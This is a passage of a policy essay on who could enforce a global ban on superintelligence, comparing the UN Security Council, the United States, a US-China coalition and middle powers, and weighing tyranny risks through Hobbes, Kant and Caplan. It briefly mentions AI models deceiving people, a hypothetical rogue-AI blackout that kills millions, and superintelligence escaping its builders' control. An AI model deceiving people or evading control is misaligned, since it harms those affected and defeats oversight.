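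Later resolutions banned most of North Korea's exports and capped its oil imports. North Korea tested five more bombs anyway and now has perhaps fifty. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed further sanctions, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored existing sanctions. North Korea should have been an easy case, because it is poor, isolated and has no veto.

The veto is the main reason to doubt that the Security Council could enforce a ban. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no vote against it from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. The Council could not punish any of those five for breaking a ban, which is why Baruch wanted to remove the veto for atomic offenses in 1946. It would also struggle to punish their allies. Suppose each of the five independently lets a resolution against some other country pass 80% of the time.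 All five would let it pass only 0.8^5, or about 33%, of the time. With two vetoes instead of five, the figure would be 64%. The real gap is smaller, because Britain, France and the United States usually vote the same way, but the calculation gives some idea of why MIRI wanted fewer governments involved.

The Council could still be useful once Washington and Beijing had agreed on a ban. They could then bring it to the Council to make it binding on every other country, as they did with the North Korean sanctions. Russia, France or Britain could veto it, but they would be opposing both superpowers.

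### The United States alone

The United States is the only plausible hegemon for AI, meaning a state strong enough to set the rules for others. American firms design most of the world's AI chips and own most of its AI computing power. The US government has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and it persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of their chip-making machines too. It can also cut foreign banks off from the dollar, and the roughly fifty countries it has promised to defend would be reluctant to defy it. Pressure of this kind would probably make a small country that rejected the ban give in long before anyone discussed bombing it.

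China could hold out for much longer. Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, a reprint from The Economist, puts China's computing power at about one-seventh of America's. That sounds like a commanding lead, but better algorithms would wear it away. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, China could do with its present chips what the United States can do today in

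ln 7 / ln 3 ≈ 1.8 years.

At sixfold a year, it would take about thirteen months. These figures assume that China gets no more chips, but it makes its own and smugglers bring in more. So a chip embargo could give the United States perhaps a year or two, after which it would have to persuade China to stop or risk a war with a nuclear power.

Persuading China would be hard because its officials suspect that American safety proposals are meant to keep China behind. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Joe Biden, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American attempt to limit a capability as a trap. A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another means of containment, according to The Korea Times' *The art of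 not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). In July, Xi Jinping said that AI must always remain under human control, but in the same remarks opposed "placing one country's security over that of others".

Americans keep giving Beijing reasons for this suspicion. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in September 2026, he also wanted to stop China from buying chip-making equipment and using foreign data centers. Chinese state media called the slowdown a ploy, understandably, because the proposal would have China slow down and lose its suppliers too. Amodei may well have been sincere about the danger, since a ban does need control over chips, but the same measures would serve a country that only wanted to stay ahead.

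President Trump has been plainer about his aims. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes him telling the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", that America leads China by a lot, and that "we're going to keep it that way". After saying this, he would struggle to convince anyone that he was stopping their AI projects for the good of humanity.

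The one real advantage of American enforcement would be speed. A president alone can order a military strike or impose many sanctions, without asking the other fourteen members of the Security Council. But nobody outside the country could make the United States obey its own ban, and it has the most to gain in the short run from breaking it.

### Washington and Beijing together

MIRI would put the two strongest countries, the United States and China, jointly in charge. Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by the two could bring in nearly every other state by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and by imposing sanctions where that was not enough. They expect that a sufficiently worried coalition could suppress the work of any country that still refused. That seems right for most countries. Hardly any government could withstand losing trade with both superpowers,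 and a holdout under pressure from one could no longer turn to the other for chips or protection.

The coalition would work very differently when the suspect was one of its own leaders, because the Executive Council acts by consensus. Compare a suspected violation in Brazil with one in China:

| | Brazil is the suspect | China is the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Short-notice inspection | Washington and Beijing can order one | China can block it |
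| Finding of a violation | Needs both governments to agree | China can presumably block it |
| Joint sanctions | The Council can call for them | China can block them |
| Action by one country | Allowed under Article XII | Allowed under Article XII, but may start a war between nuclear powers |

Brazil would be taking orders from governments it could not hope to defeat, and it would have no vote on the Council. China would obey only as long as it thought cheating would do it more harm than good. The United States could respond to Chinese cheating by restarting its own training runs, imposing sanctions, sabotaging the project or leaving the agreement, and China could do much the same in return. So the two superpowers would deter each other, much as they would under MAIM, but with inspectors, a register of chips and an agreed limit.

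Deterrence of this kind has kept some arms agreements going for a long time. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no court either. In 1983 American satellites found the Soviet Union building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The United States complained for years, and in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation and his government agreed to tear down the unfinished radar. The treaty survived, which is encouraging. But settling the dispute took six years, which would be too slow if the violation were a superintelligence that could kill everyone in the meantime.

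The two countries' threats would also be unequal. The United States has about seven times China's computing power, so it could resume the race from a much better position and would have less to fear if the agreement collapsed. It would also be giving up more by signing. China would need another source of leverage, and it has one in rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It restricted exports of them during a trade dispute in 2025, and the two governments agreed to a truce.

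Legitimacy would be a problem. India has 1.4 billion people, nuclear weapons and a large software industry, but it would have no say over a limit that applied to its universities. France and Britain both have AI companies and a veto on the UN Security Council, but they would have no seat on the new body. Nearly every country eventually joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was also unequal, but that treaty offered them help with nuclear power and a promise of disarmament talks. Access to American and Chinese data centers is a weaker offer, especially to a country that already worries about depending on them. Scher and colleagues say the new body could admit other important states, though each new member with a veto would make it harder for the body to act.

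### Pressure from middle powers

In 2025, authors from ControlAI and Conjecture, an AI company in London, proposed that middle powers act without waiting for the superpowers. The middle powers could agree to stop their own superintelligence research, then use their markets and supply chains to press everyone else to stop.

Their leverage is larger than it might seem. ASML is Dutch and gets the mirrors for its chip-making machines from Zeiss in Germany. Japanese firms supply many of the chemicals, and two South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory. If those four countries stopped exports together, nobody could build another frontier chip factory for years. American companies also earn a good deal of their revenue abroad. In *Statement*, a response to the UN debates, Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, urges every country to license AI developers and to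 bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market.

Controlling the supply chain mostly restricts future chips. Running at half speed, the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could repeat the computation used to train Grok 4 in about a week. An embargo that began tomorrow would leave those chips working, probably for several years. Nobody knows whether superintelligence needs far more computing power than anyone has now. If it does, the existing chips matter less, because the embargo would prevent the necessary growth.

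Market pressure has a similar weakness. A company will leave a market if obeying its rules would cost more than the market is worth. Europe can make American firms redesign a privacy notice, but a ban would require them to give up what they see as their whole future business. The firms might prefer to do without European customers for a while. The American government could also retaliate. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defense, and ASML's machines contain American parts that Washington could withhold.

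Middle powers could more easily claim to act fairly, at least if they had stopped their own projects first, because they would be asking others to accept only what they had accepted themselves. A dozen of them together could also change the debate inside the superpowers. A senator who thinks a ban is pointless because other countries will keep building might reconsider if most of them had stopped. But this persuasion would take several years, and it would do little to stop a training run due to finish next month.

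Put side by side, the candidates look roughly like this:

| | Power to compel | Reach over the US and China | Legitimacy | Acting in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Great, if the five permanent members allow it | None, since both have a veto | Strongest in law, though many countries resent the veto | Usually slow |
| United States | Great against most countries | Little over China, and none over itself | Weak | Fast, but the president doesn't want a ban |
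| US-China coalition | Greatest against everyone else | Only through mutual threats | Weak among excluded countries | Fast if both agree |
| Middle powers | Moderate | Some, through trade | Fairly good | Slow |

A joint American and Chinese effort is the most convincing of these options, mainly because both countries would consent rather than be forced. MIRI seems to have chosen well in that respect. But the coalition could enforce a ban on the rest of the world and still be unable to enforce it on its own leaders, so a lot depends on whether those leaders want one.

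### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The United States and China have so far agreed on very little. They held their first dedicated talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, after Biden and Xi approved the idea at a summit in California the previous November. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, similarly says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese officials were courteous but sought geopolitical advantage. These are American accounts, and a Chinese official might reply that export controls were the most important AI issue between the two countries.

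Later in 2024, in Peru, both governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan said this proved they could "do something on AI", and he urged the incoming Trump administration to keep talking. The administration showed little interest until spring 2026, when Anthropic's model Mythos turned out to be alarmingly good at breaking into computer systems. In May, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to restart the dialogue.

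American officials wanted a joint working group, staffed by technical experts with the authority to negotiate, before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September. Instead, after several delays, AI became one item in trade talks between Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier. Relations had also soured that month. On 8 September the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American models, a practice known as distillation. China's commerce ministry called distillation normal in the industry and threatened to retaliate if Washington punished anyone for it.

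Before the visit, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but saw room for narrower cooperation on the worst dangers. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, expected little more than a statement of principles and said that real progress "might also need some accident or crisis". VOA has since reported an agreement between the leaders on human control of military AI. This is welcome and seems to be the same kind of agreement as the Peru accord, but it is hardly a step towards an enforced halt, because a rule about who controls a weapon doesn't limit how capable anyone may make an AI.

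Chinese views may be changing. Center thinks more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously, and that China's leaders speak about them a little more openly. Concordia AI, a group that studies AI safety in China, found that the number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety published each month rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. But it also found that only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety test results with any model in the past year.

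Center also warns that Chinese firms are only a few months behind, and that if American companies get stuck arguing about safety, Beijing might wait and sell its own models around the world. This is the assurance problem again, since Beijing could take the danger seriously and still prefer to let the Americans stop first.

### What leaders asked for at the UN

The UN General Assembly in September 2026 was the closest thing yet to a worldwide political debate on superintelligence. A UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". Aguirre reports that Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address, and Presidents Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland wanted stronger controls. Trump said again that he opposed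 a "globalist scheme to control" the technology.

The next day the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, shared standards for testing models, and better disclosure of incidents. These requests are far weaker than asking the Council to order every state to stop building superintelligence. The United States would veto such an order while Trump holds his present view.

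The declaration is some evidence about middle powers, since twenty-two governments publicly endorsed the principle of human control without waiting for the United States. But that is about one in nine UN members, and endorsing a principle is much easier than imposing an embargo. A government could test how serious they are by asking which of them would stop exporting chip-making equipment, or close its market to a company that continued training.

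### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most ambitious proposal in Congress is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September. It would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence in the United States. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need the department's approval before releasing a model.

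The bill's penalties include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, which reprints the sponsors' announcement. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could order a dangerous AI taken offline, modified or disabled. The sponsors also want the department to supervise the destruction of a superintelligence, though Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably consider that impossible once it exists.

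The bill's international part is much milder than MIRI's draft, and Sanders and Casar's announcement doesn't propose bombing. The bill would make it American policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world through international agreements, cooperation with allies, and measures such as export controls. The new department would work on the agreements with the State Department. Sanders and Casar would therefore use some of the hegemon's tools in the hope of getting a treaty.

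The bill would also stop American companies, which no foreign enforcer could do reliably. A court can send an executive to prison without risking a war. If Congress passed it, ordinary domestic law would work far better against most of the world's frontier developers than anything in the UN Charter. Casar has said that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. The objection is serious, because Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The reply is that Beijing is more likely to negotiate with a country that has already stopped.

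The bill's scope is less clear. Sanders and Casar's public summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Their later announcement refers to AI that exceeds humans across most domains. The earlier wording would cover human-level AI and perhaps some systems already on sale, depending on how a court read "broad range". Both versions also include AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, a criterion close to MIRI's definition.

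The bill separately forbids systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as deceiving humans, modifying their own functions, or helping someone design a biological weapon. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. The criticism seems fair, because today's models do sometimes deceive people, and a prosecutor could find it hard to say which of them were illegal. MIRI's draft avoids the problem by counting operations, which an inspector can check, but it also forbids some harmless models.

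Several employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself. The bill also fits an unusual political alignment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon already both oppose data centers. But the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants stronger safeguards and a verifiable deal with China, praised the sponsors without endorsing their ban and asked for a more measured approach.

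When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill is still in committee and will lapse if it has not passed by the time a new Congress meets in January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

### Why some negotiators doubt there will be a treaty

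In 2024, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI, published an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the American government. They later interviewed leading arms control negotiators and wrote up the results in "Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty". They discussed their conclusions with Shapira on his podcast.

Jeremie Harris calls a treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. That takes two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if they all vote. In 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty banning all nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48, even though the United States had already stopped testing. The New START treaty with Russia got 71 votes in 2010, but it limited weapons that both countries already had in excess. A treaty that gave China a veto over American training runs would be much harder to get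 through the Senate.

A president can get around the Senate by making a political commitment instead of a treaty, as Barack Obama did with Iran in 2015. But the next president can leave just as easily, as Donald Trump did in 2018. China's leaders would remember this if an American president offered them a halt lasting decades on his own signature. So a president could agree to a ban quickly without the Senate, but the Senate is a real obstacle to making one last.

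The Harris brothers expect the United States and China to reach a deal quickly after a disaster. Jeremie Harris describes a scenario in which a rogue AI incident cuts power to 93 million people for a month and kills two million. He expects Trump to then meet Xi directly and agree on a slowdown. He adds that the United States would have to make sure China had stopped, and that it lacks the technology to verify this with confidence. The brothers therefore want Washington to prepare its enforcement tools now.

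Yudkowsky wanted the threat of force made in public, but Jeremie Harris disagrees. When Shapira asked whether the government should have bombs ready in case data centers went rogue, Harris answered that "certain things don't have to be said". Each approach suits a different kind of country. Beijing already knows what American bombers can do, and a public ultimatum would make backing down humiliating. A middle-sized country that had never imagined being bombed over a data center might need to hear the warning.

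Some historical evidence suggests that a disaster would speed up agreement. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline and signed the partial test ban within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted two conventions within five months, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries affected. But those agreements were modest. None required a country to give up nuclear power or nuclear weapons, and a binding convention on reactor safety took another eight years. Similarly, the Hugging Face attack has so far led to many speeches and bills but no limits.

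An incident that killed two million people would frighten governments more than one that killed nobody, but it might not make them cooperate. If the AI were Chinese, or if each government suspected the other of causing the blackout, the result could be a military crisis instead of a summit. Scher and colleagues also want measures prepared in advance, so that alarmed leaders can adopt them quickly. In practice that would mean having trained inspectors, a list of large data centers and an agreed way to turn them off, since many of the better verification tools are still years away.

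## Would the enforcer be a world sovereign, and who would restrain it?

A coalition with trained inspectors, a list of the world's data centers and a claimed right to bomb them would have more power over other countries' technology than any international body has today. The classic argument that people need an overwhelming power above them comes from *Leviathan*, which the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes published in 1651, at the end of a civil war. He called such a power the sovereign and thought nobody could safely restrain it.

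### Hobbes's argument

Chapter 13 of Hobbes's *Leviathan* argues that people are roughly equal because the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or with help. Nobody is therefore safe where no common authority keeps the peace, and a sensible person will attack before a neighbor does, even if both would rather be left alone. Hobbes counts this as war even when nobody is fighting, because everyone knows that the others are ready to fight. Under these conditions nobody bothers to farm, trade or build, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

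Promises don't solve the problem, because the side that keeps its promise first has no assurance that the other will follow. Hobbes writes in chapter 17, "Covenants, without the sword, are but words." He also rejects the less drastic remedy of an alliance, because allies who each follow their own judgment will quarrel, and a common enemy unites them only until they defeat it or some of them come to see it as a friend. A coalition against superintelligence could break up the same way if one member decided that its own system would be safe.

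Hobbes therefore concludes that everyone must give up the right to govern himself to one person or one assembly. Chapter 18 of *Leviathan* gives this sovereign the right to make laws, settle disputes, decide on war and peace, and control which opinions people may publish. The sovereign makes no contract with its subjects, so they cannot accuse it of breaking one. If they could, there would be no judge to decide the case, and both sides would go back to fighting.

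A sovereign can arise by agreement or by conquest. In chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that the sovereign has the same rights in both cases, and that people submit out of fear in both. When they agree, they fear one another, and when they are conquered, they fear the conqueror. But the conquered become subjects only when they promise obedience in return for their lives.

### Do states need a superior too?

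Hobbes compared kings to gladiators, with their weapons pointed at each other and spies in each other's countries, but he did not call for a world government. He thought people could live with this situation because rulers protect their subjects' work, so war between states does not bring the misery that individuals suffer without a government.

Nuclear weapons made that exception doubtful, since a king cannot protect his subjects' work from a missile. Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* lists Albert Einstein and the political scientists Hans Morgenthau and Alexander Wendt among those who concluded that only a world state could reliably end the danger. If Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, the exception looks weaker still, because a middling country or a company could kill everyone in the strongest country. That would bring back the equality that makes individuals so unsafe.

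Hobbes's argument only partly applies to a ban on superintelligence. In his account, people submit to a sovereign because they fear being killed by each other. Most governments that feared superintelligence would stop building it without a sovereign, so the coalition would need an enforcer mainly against governments that didn't fear it. Those governments would lack the fear that leads Hobbes's people to accept a sovereign, so the enforcer's power over them would look more like conquest than agreement.

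### How sovereign is MIRI's enforcer?

The MIRI draft gives its Executive Council some of the powers that Hobbes considered essential:

| Power of a sovereign | What the draft provides | How close is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Making rules | The Council amends the agreement without other members' votes, and its rules deny large chip clusters to non-parties | Close, on this one subject |
| Judging breaches | The Council rules on complaints, but any member may act on its own view of the evidence | Partly |
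| Using force | The Council can recommend force, but only members have any | Not close |
| Barring exit | A member may leave, but without its large clusters and still open to attack | Close |
| Being above the law | The limits bind the United States and China, but each can presumably block a ruling against itself | Partly |

Hobbes would have thought the Council badly designed. He accepted that an assembly could be sovereign if a majority could decide for all of it. But in chapter 16 of *Leviathan* he warned that a small assembly with an even number of members is often unable to act because the votes are tied. The Council starts with two members. He would also have objected to letting each member judge when to use force, because a sovereign is supposed to end that situation.

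Modern theorists set a similar test. In Wendt's definition, which Craig adopts, a world state has a monopoly of force that its subjects regard as legitimate, can make and enforce law over all of them, and can act as a single body. Under the draft, the CTB has no monopoly of force because it has inspectors but no soldiers, and it can act as a single body only when Washington and Beijing agree. Craig argues that a world government without a monopoly of force could not make existing states obey, and would end in collapse or a war with a nuclear power.

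The arrangement in MIRI's draft most closely resembles a condominium, in which two states jointly rule a territory. Britain and France governed the New Hebrides (now Vanuatu) this way from 1906 to 1980, each with its own police. MIRI's version would cover an industry instead of a territory. Brazil, for example, would have something close to a sovereign above it, but only on large-scale AI. The United States and China would remain armed rivals with no sovereign above them, as in Hobbes's comparison of kings to gladiators, though they would have inspectors in each other's data centers.

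### Could it grow into a tyranny?

Critics of world government worry more about what an enforcer could become than about what it is at first. Its purpose might widen. In 1815 Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia renewed their alliance to keep Napoleon's family off the French throne. Five years later three of them claimed a general right to put down revolutions in other countries, and Austria sent an army into Naples. An article on FEE, a libertarian website, similarly argues that the constitutional limits on federations tend to give way in a crisis. It notes that the central governments of the United States, Canada and Australia have all gained a great deal of power over time.

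A ban on building superintelligence would push its enforcer toward becoming a world sovereign even if nobody in charge was ambitious. As algorithms improve, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers to be equally sure that nobody was breaking the ban, so even honest officials would have good reason to keep asking for more power.

The strongest members might also use the inspectors for their own purposes. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping. Since the CTB would share everything it learned with the United States and China, both would know much about every other member's computing and research.

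The enforcer might also never disband. The two governments that run the Council would decide when the danger had passed, and they would lose their privileged position by admitting that it had.

Immanuel Kant gave an early version of this warning in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He thought that separate states, even hostile ones, were better than their fusion under a single power that had outgrown the rest. He argued that laws weaken as a government's territory expands, so a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and finally collapse into anarchy. He wanted a peace that rested on balance and vigorous competition between states, and contrasted it with despotism "on the graveyard of freedom". His point about distance is weaker now that a camera can send pictures from a data center on the other side of the world in under a second. A modern universal monarchy might therefore be less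 likely to fall apart, so its despotism could last longer.

The economist Bryan Caplan has examined how long such a regime could last, and 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* draws on his 2008 essay "The Totalitarian Threat". Nazi Germany lost a war to outside powers, while the Soviet Union and China softened after Stalin and Mao died and less committed leaders took over. In a 2005 Econlib post, Caplan argues that rival free countries contribute to this softening, because a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders learn from the outside world or fall dangerously behind, and what they see there weakens their faith in the system. The future leaders of a world government would have no outside world to learn from.

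Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years, and then last for at least another thousand, at 5%, in a passage he quotes on Econlib (2008). The essay also gives conditional estimates. If the number of independent countries doesn't fall, the figure is 0.1%, and if it falls to one, 25%. He argues that people who turn to world government to prevent other catastrophes could easily be preparing the way for this one. (*Vulnerable World* critics say much the same about Bostrom's case for global policing, for example in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*.)

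The legal scholar Ilya Somin adds, on The Volokh Conspiracy, that a global tyranny would have no rival to overthrow it or show its people a better alternative. In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, he points out that people who suffered under its policies could not escape by moving. But he guesses that even if a world government formed, the chance of it turning totalitarian within a century or two would be far below 50%.

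How much tyranny risk a ban could justify depends on how much it would reduce the risk of extinction. To illustrate with guessed numbers, suppose a ban would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 5%, and that a lasting world tyranny would be as bad as extinction. The ban is then worthwhile only if it adds less than five percentage points to the chance of tyranny. If it raised that chance from 0.1% to 25%, it would do far more harm than good. But for someone who thinks the ban would cut the chance of extinction from 95% to 50%, it would still be worthwhile despite the same increase in tyranny risk.

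Caplan's 25% doesn't apply directly to the MIRI draft, which leaves about 190 governments in place with their own armies, taxes and borders. His mechanism might still have a small effect. If the ban froze AI everywhere, a closed regime could isolate itself without falling behind in AI, though it would still fall behind in everything else.

### Is MIRI's comparison fair?

Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could misuse centralized data centers, monitored training and lists of researchers, but they argue that the present course is far more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, and others would have few ways to stop them from ruling permanently. A ban would give the world time to set up better institutions first. They add that much of the machinery already exists,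 since the American government runs extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts what people may publish about nuclear weapons.

Caplan's argument partly supports this reply. An obedient superintelligence would not grow old or lose faith in the regime, so a dictator who had one might solve the problem of succession.

But the reply works only if the superintelligence obeys somebody, and MIRI's main argument is that it probably won't. Suppose somebody does build one, and that half of all controlled superintelligences would lead to lasting tyranny:

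| Chance that the builders lose control | Chance of lasting tyranny |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 45% |

The one-half is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. Concentration of power is a strong reason for a ban if you think developers will probably keep control of superintelligence, and a minor one if you agree with Yudkowsky that they won't. So the reply should appeal most to people who find the extinction argument unconvincing.

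The number of people in control also supports MIRI's case less than it seems to. The Council has two members, so final decisions under the draft could rest with one American president and one Chinese leader, which is no improvement on one to ten people. The better argument is that an inspectorate and a right to forbid training runs are much weaker instruments than a superintelligence, and that other governments, voters and armies could still resist whoever misused them.

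Scher and colleagues also compare a ban that works as intended with a race that almost nobody supervises. Many critics of a ban favor a third option, in which a government would license developers, keep several of them at roughly equal strength and give courts power over all of them. That might fail too, especially if one company's AI began improving itself and left the others behind. When the world eventually built superintelligence, as the draft intends, the founding members of the Council would be very well placed to control it.

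MIRI's case for a ban is therefore stronger than the case for an unsupervised race, but MIRI has not shown that a ban would concentrate power less than strict regulation would.

### Which safeguards does the draft contain?

Scher and colleagues suggest limiting the danger through multilateral control, narrow legal powers and transparency. Their text contains some of each but leaves out several restraints that people living under a powerful government would normally expect.

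| Safeguard | What the draft contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow purpose | Attackers may not annex territory, change a regime or take resources | A fixed list of forbidden work, since officials can extend it |
| Multilateral control | Council decisions need both governments | A second government's consent before a strike |
| Publicity | An attacker publishes its reasons and its targets | A deadline, since it may wait until "security permits" |
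| Expiry | Emergency rule changes lapse after 30 days, and the Director-General serves at most eight years | An end date for the agreement or for the right to use force |
| Courts | Members can complain about misuse of force, and the Council reviews every attack | An independent judge |
| Compensation | Article XII contains none | Payment for a strike made in error |

Classics of Strategy's *Kant and the Birth of Modern Idealism* explains that Kant considered an action affecting other people's rights wrong if the principle behind it could not be made public. He applied this test to preventive war. If small states announced that they would attack any neighbor that grew too strong, the neighbor would attack first, so announcing the principle would defeat its purpose. An announced threat to bomb data centers might have the same effect by making a developer hide its chips or hurry, though it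 might also deter the developer, as Yudkowsky hopes. Kant added that passing the test does not make a policy just, because a power much stronger than everyone else has no need to hide its intentions. The United States and China fit that description fairly well.

Expiry dates have a mixed record. The Roman Republic let a dictator take command in an emergency, normally for no more than six months, and for about three centuries dictators gave the office up. Then Sulla held it without a time limit, and Julius Caesar took it for life. An expiry date on the whole AI ban would also be dangerous, because either superpower could refuse to renew the ban while superintelligence was still a threat. It would be safer to let only the right to use force expire, say every five years, and leave the limits on training in place.

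A court could restrain even a powerful enforcer. After the attacks of September 2001, the UN Security Council told every country to freeze the assets of people it linked to al-Qaeda, including a Saudi businessman, Yassin Kadi. Kadi sued in Europe, and in 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the freeze there because nobody had shown him the evidence or given him a hearing. The Council responded the next year by appointing an ombudsperson to review such cases, but it kept Kadi on its list until 2012. If an enforcer bombed a data center, a court could not rebuild it or bring back anyone killed. Still, governments that expect a judge to read their evidence will probably check it more carefully.

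Compensation for mistaken strikes is easier to arrange. In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States blamed outdated maps and later paid $4.5 million to the victims' families and the injured, and $28 million for the building. At MIRI's price, the chips in a data center with 10,000 H100s would cost about $300 million, less than 1% of the cost of the New Carlisle site. A coalition with the money to enforce a ban could also pay for its mistakes, and having to do so might make it slightly slower to act on weak evidence.

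### What do members owe to states that never signed?

In chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes writes that someone who refuses to accept the majority's sovereign stays in the state of war, where anyone may kill him without injustice. The draft treats holdouts similarly. But this is a poor principle for a coalition that wants others to see it as lawful, because in a state of war the holdout may also attack the coalition without injustice.

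Kant thought that people without a government may be forced to join one, but that a state already has its own legal order, so others have no right to force it into a larger one. *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004) examines his fear that a union of states founded on coercion could become despotic. In MIRI's scheme, for instance, a well-governed democracy might come under two governments that its citizens never chose and cannot remove.

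Supporters of a ban can answer that the builders of superintelligence haven't asked for anyone's consent either. A government that accepts a 10% chance of extinction is risking the lives of 8.2 billion people, nearly all of them outside its borders. Supporters can add that people don't need an attacker's permission to stop him. If the danger is real, this is a good argument for a right to interrupt a dangerous training run.

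It gives much less support to denying non-parties large chip clusters altogether. A country that uses its chips only to run weather models has endangered nobody. The coalition's objection is that the country might do something dangerous later and that nobody could check.

The coalition should at least offer every non-party the option of accepting inspections without becoming a member, as Scher and colleagues already suggest for Taiwan. A country could then keep its chips without accepting the Council's authority over everything else. It would also be fair to give non-parties the same notice and five days to explain themselves that members get, except perhaps when a dangerous run is about to finish. A government that refused even neutral inspectors would have a much weaker complaint about enforcement, though it still would not have consented to it.

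Philosophers in the republican tradition hold that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with him at will, even if they never do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* describes a debate over whether a world state would secure this kind of freedom or destroy it. By this standard, the Council would dominate Brazil even if no inspector ever bothered it, unless Brazil had a vote or a judge to appeal to, and the draft provides neither.

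### Deudney's alternative to a sovereign

Daniel Deudney, an American political scientist, draws on the same republican tradition to argue that Hobbes offers a false choice between anarchy and hierarchy. In *Bounding Power*, he argues that people are insecure under both, because governments kill people too. He wants states to bind each other through shared institutions, divided powers and arms control, with no ruler above them. In a piece for the World Government Research Network, he describes such practices as a way out of anarchy that doesn't lead towards hierarchy. He also points out that a world authority would have no foreign enemies, so it would not need the kind of army that a state can turn on its own people.

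His main example is the early United States. The states gave up some powers to a union but kept their own militias, and the federal army was small. This arrangement worked for about seventy years, until eleven states tried to leave and the war that followed killed some 700,000 people. Mutual restraint had settled many disputes between the states, but not whether a member could leave, which is also one of the hardest questions for a ban on superintelligence.

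According to Deudney's *Nuclear One-Worldisms*, early thinkers about nuclear weapons who wanted to transform world politics thought a world state was necessary, while more recent ones want deep arms control and the abolition of nuclear weapons. This shift has brought them closer to Deudney's own view.

Craig doubts that this can work. He argues that Deudney's order would in practice be an American one, and that illiberal nuclear powers would reject it as Stalin rejected the Baruch Plan. He notes that in 1946 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff considered even a 99% guarantee that the other side was not cheating too weak. He thinks only a world state could give complete assurance, but that states will refuse one dominated by a single country.

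MIRI's draft partly avoids the first objection by giving China a veto, though Russia might still see it as an American and Chinese order. The second objection is harder to meet, since people who fear extinction will also want more than 99%. But Hobbes's sovereign couldn't promise that either. A world state might miss a secret project or start one of its own, and nobody could stop it.

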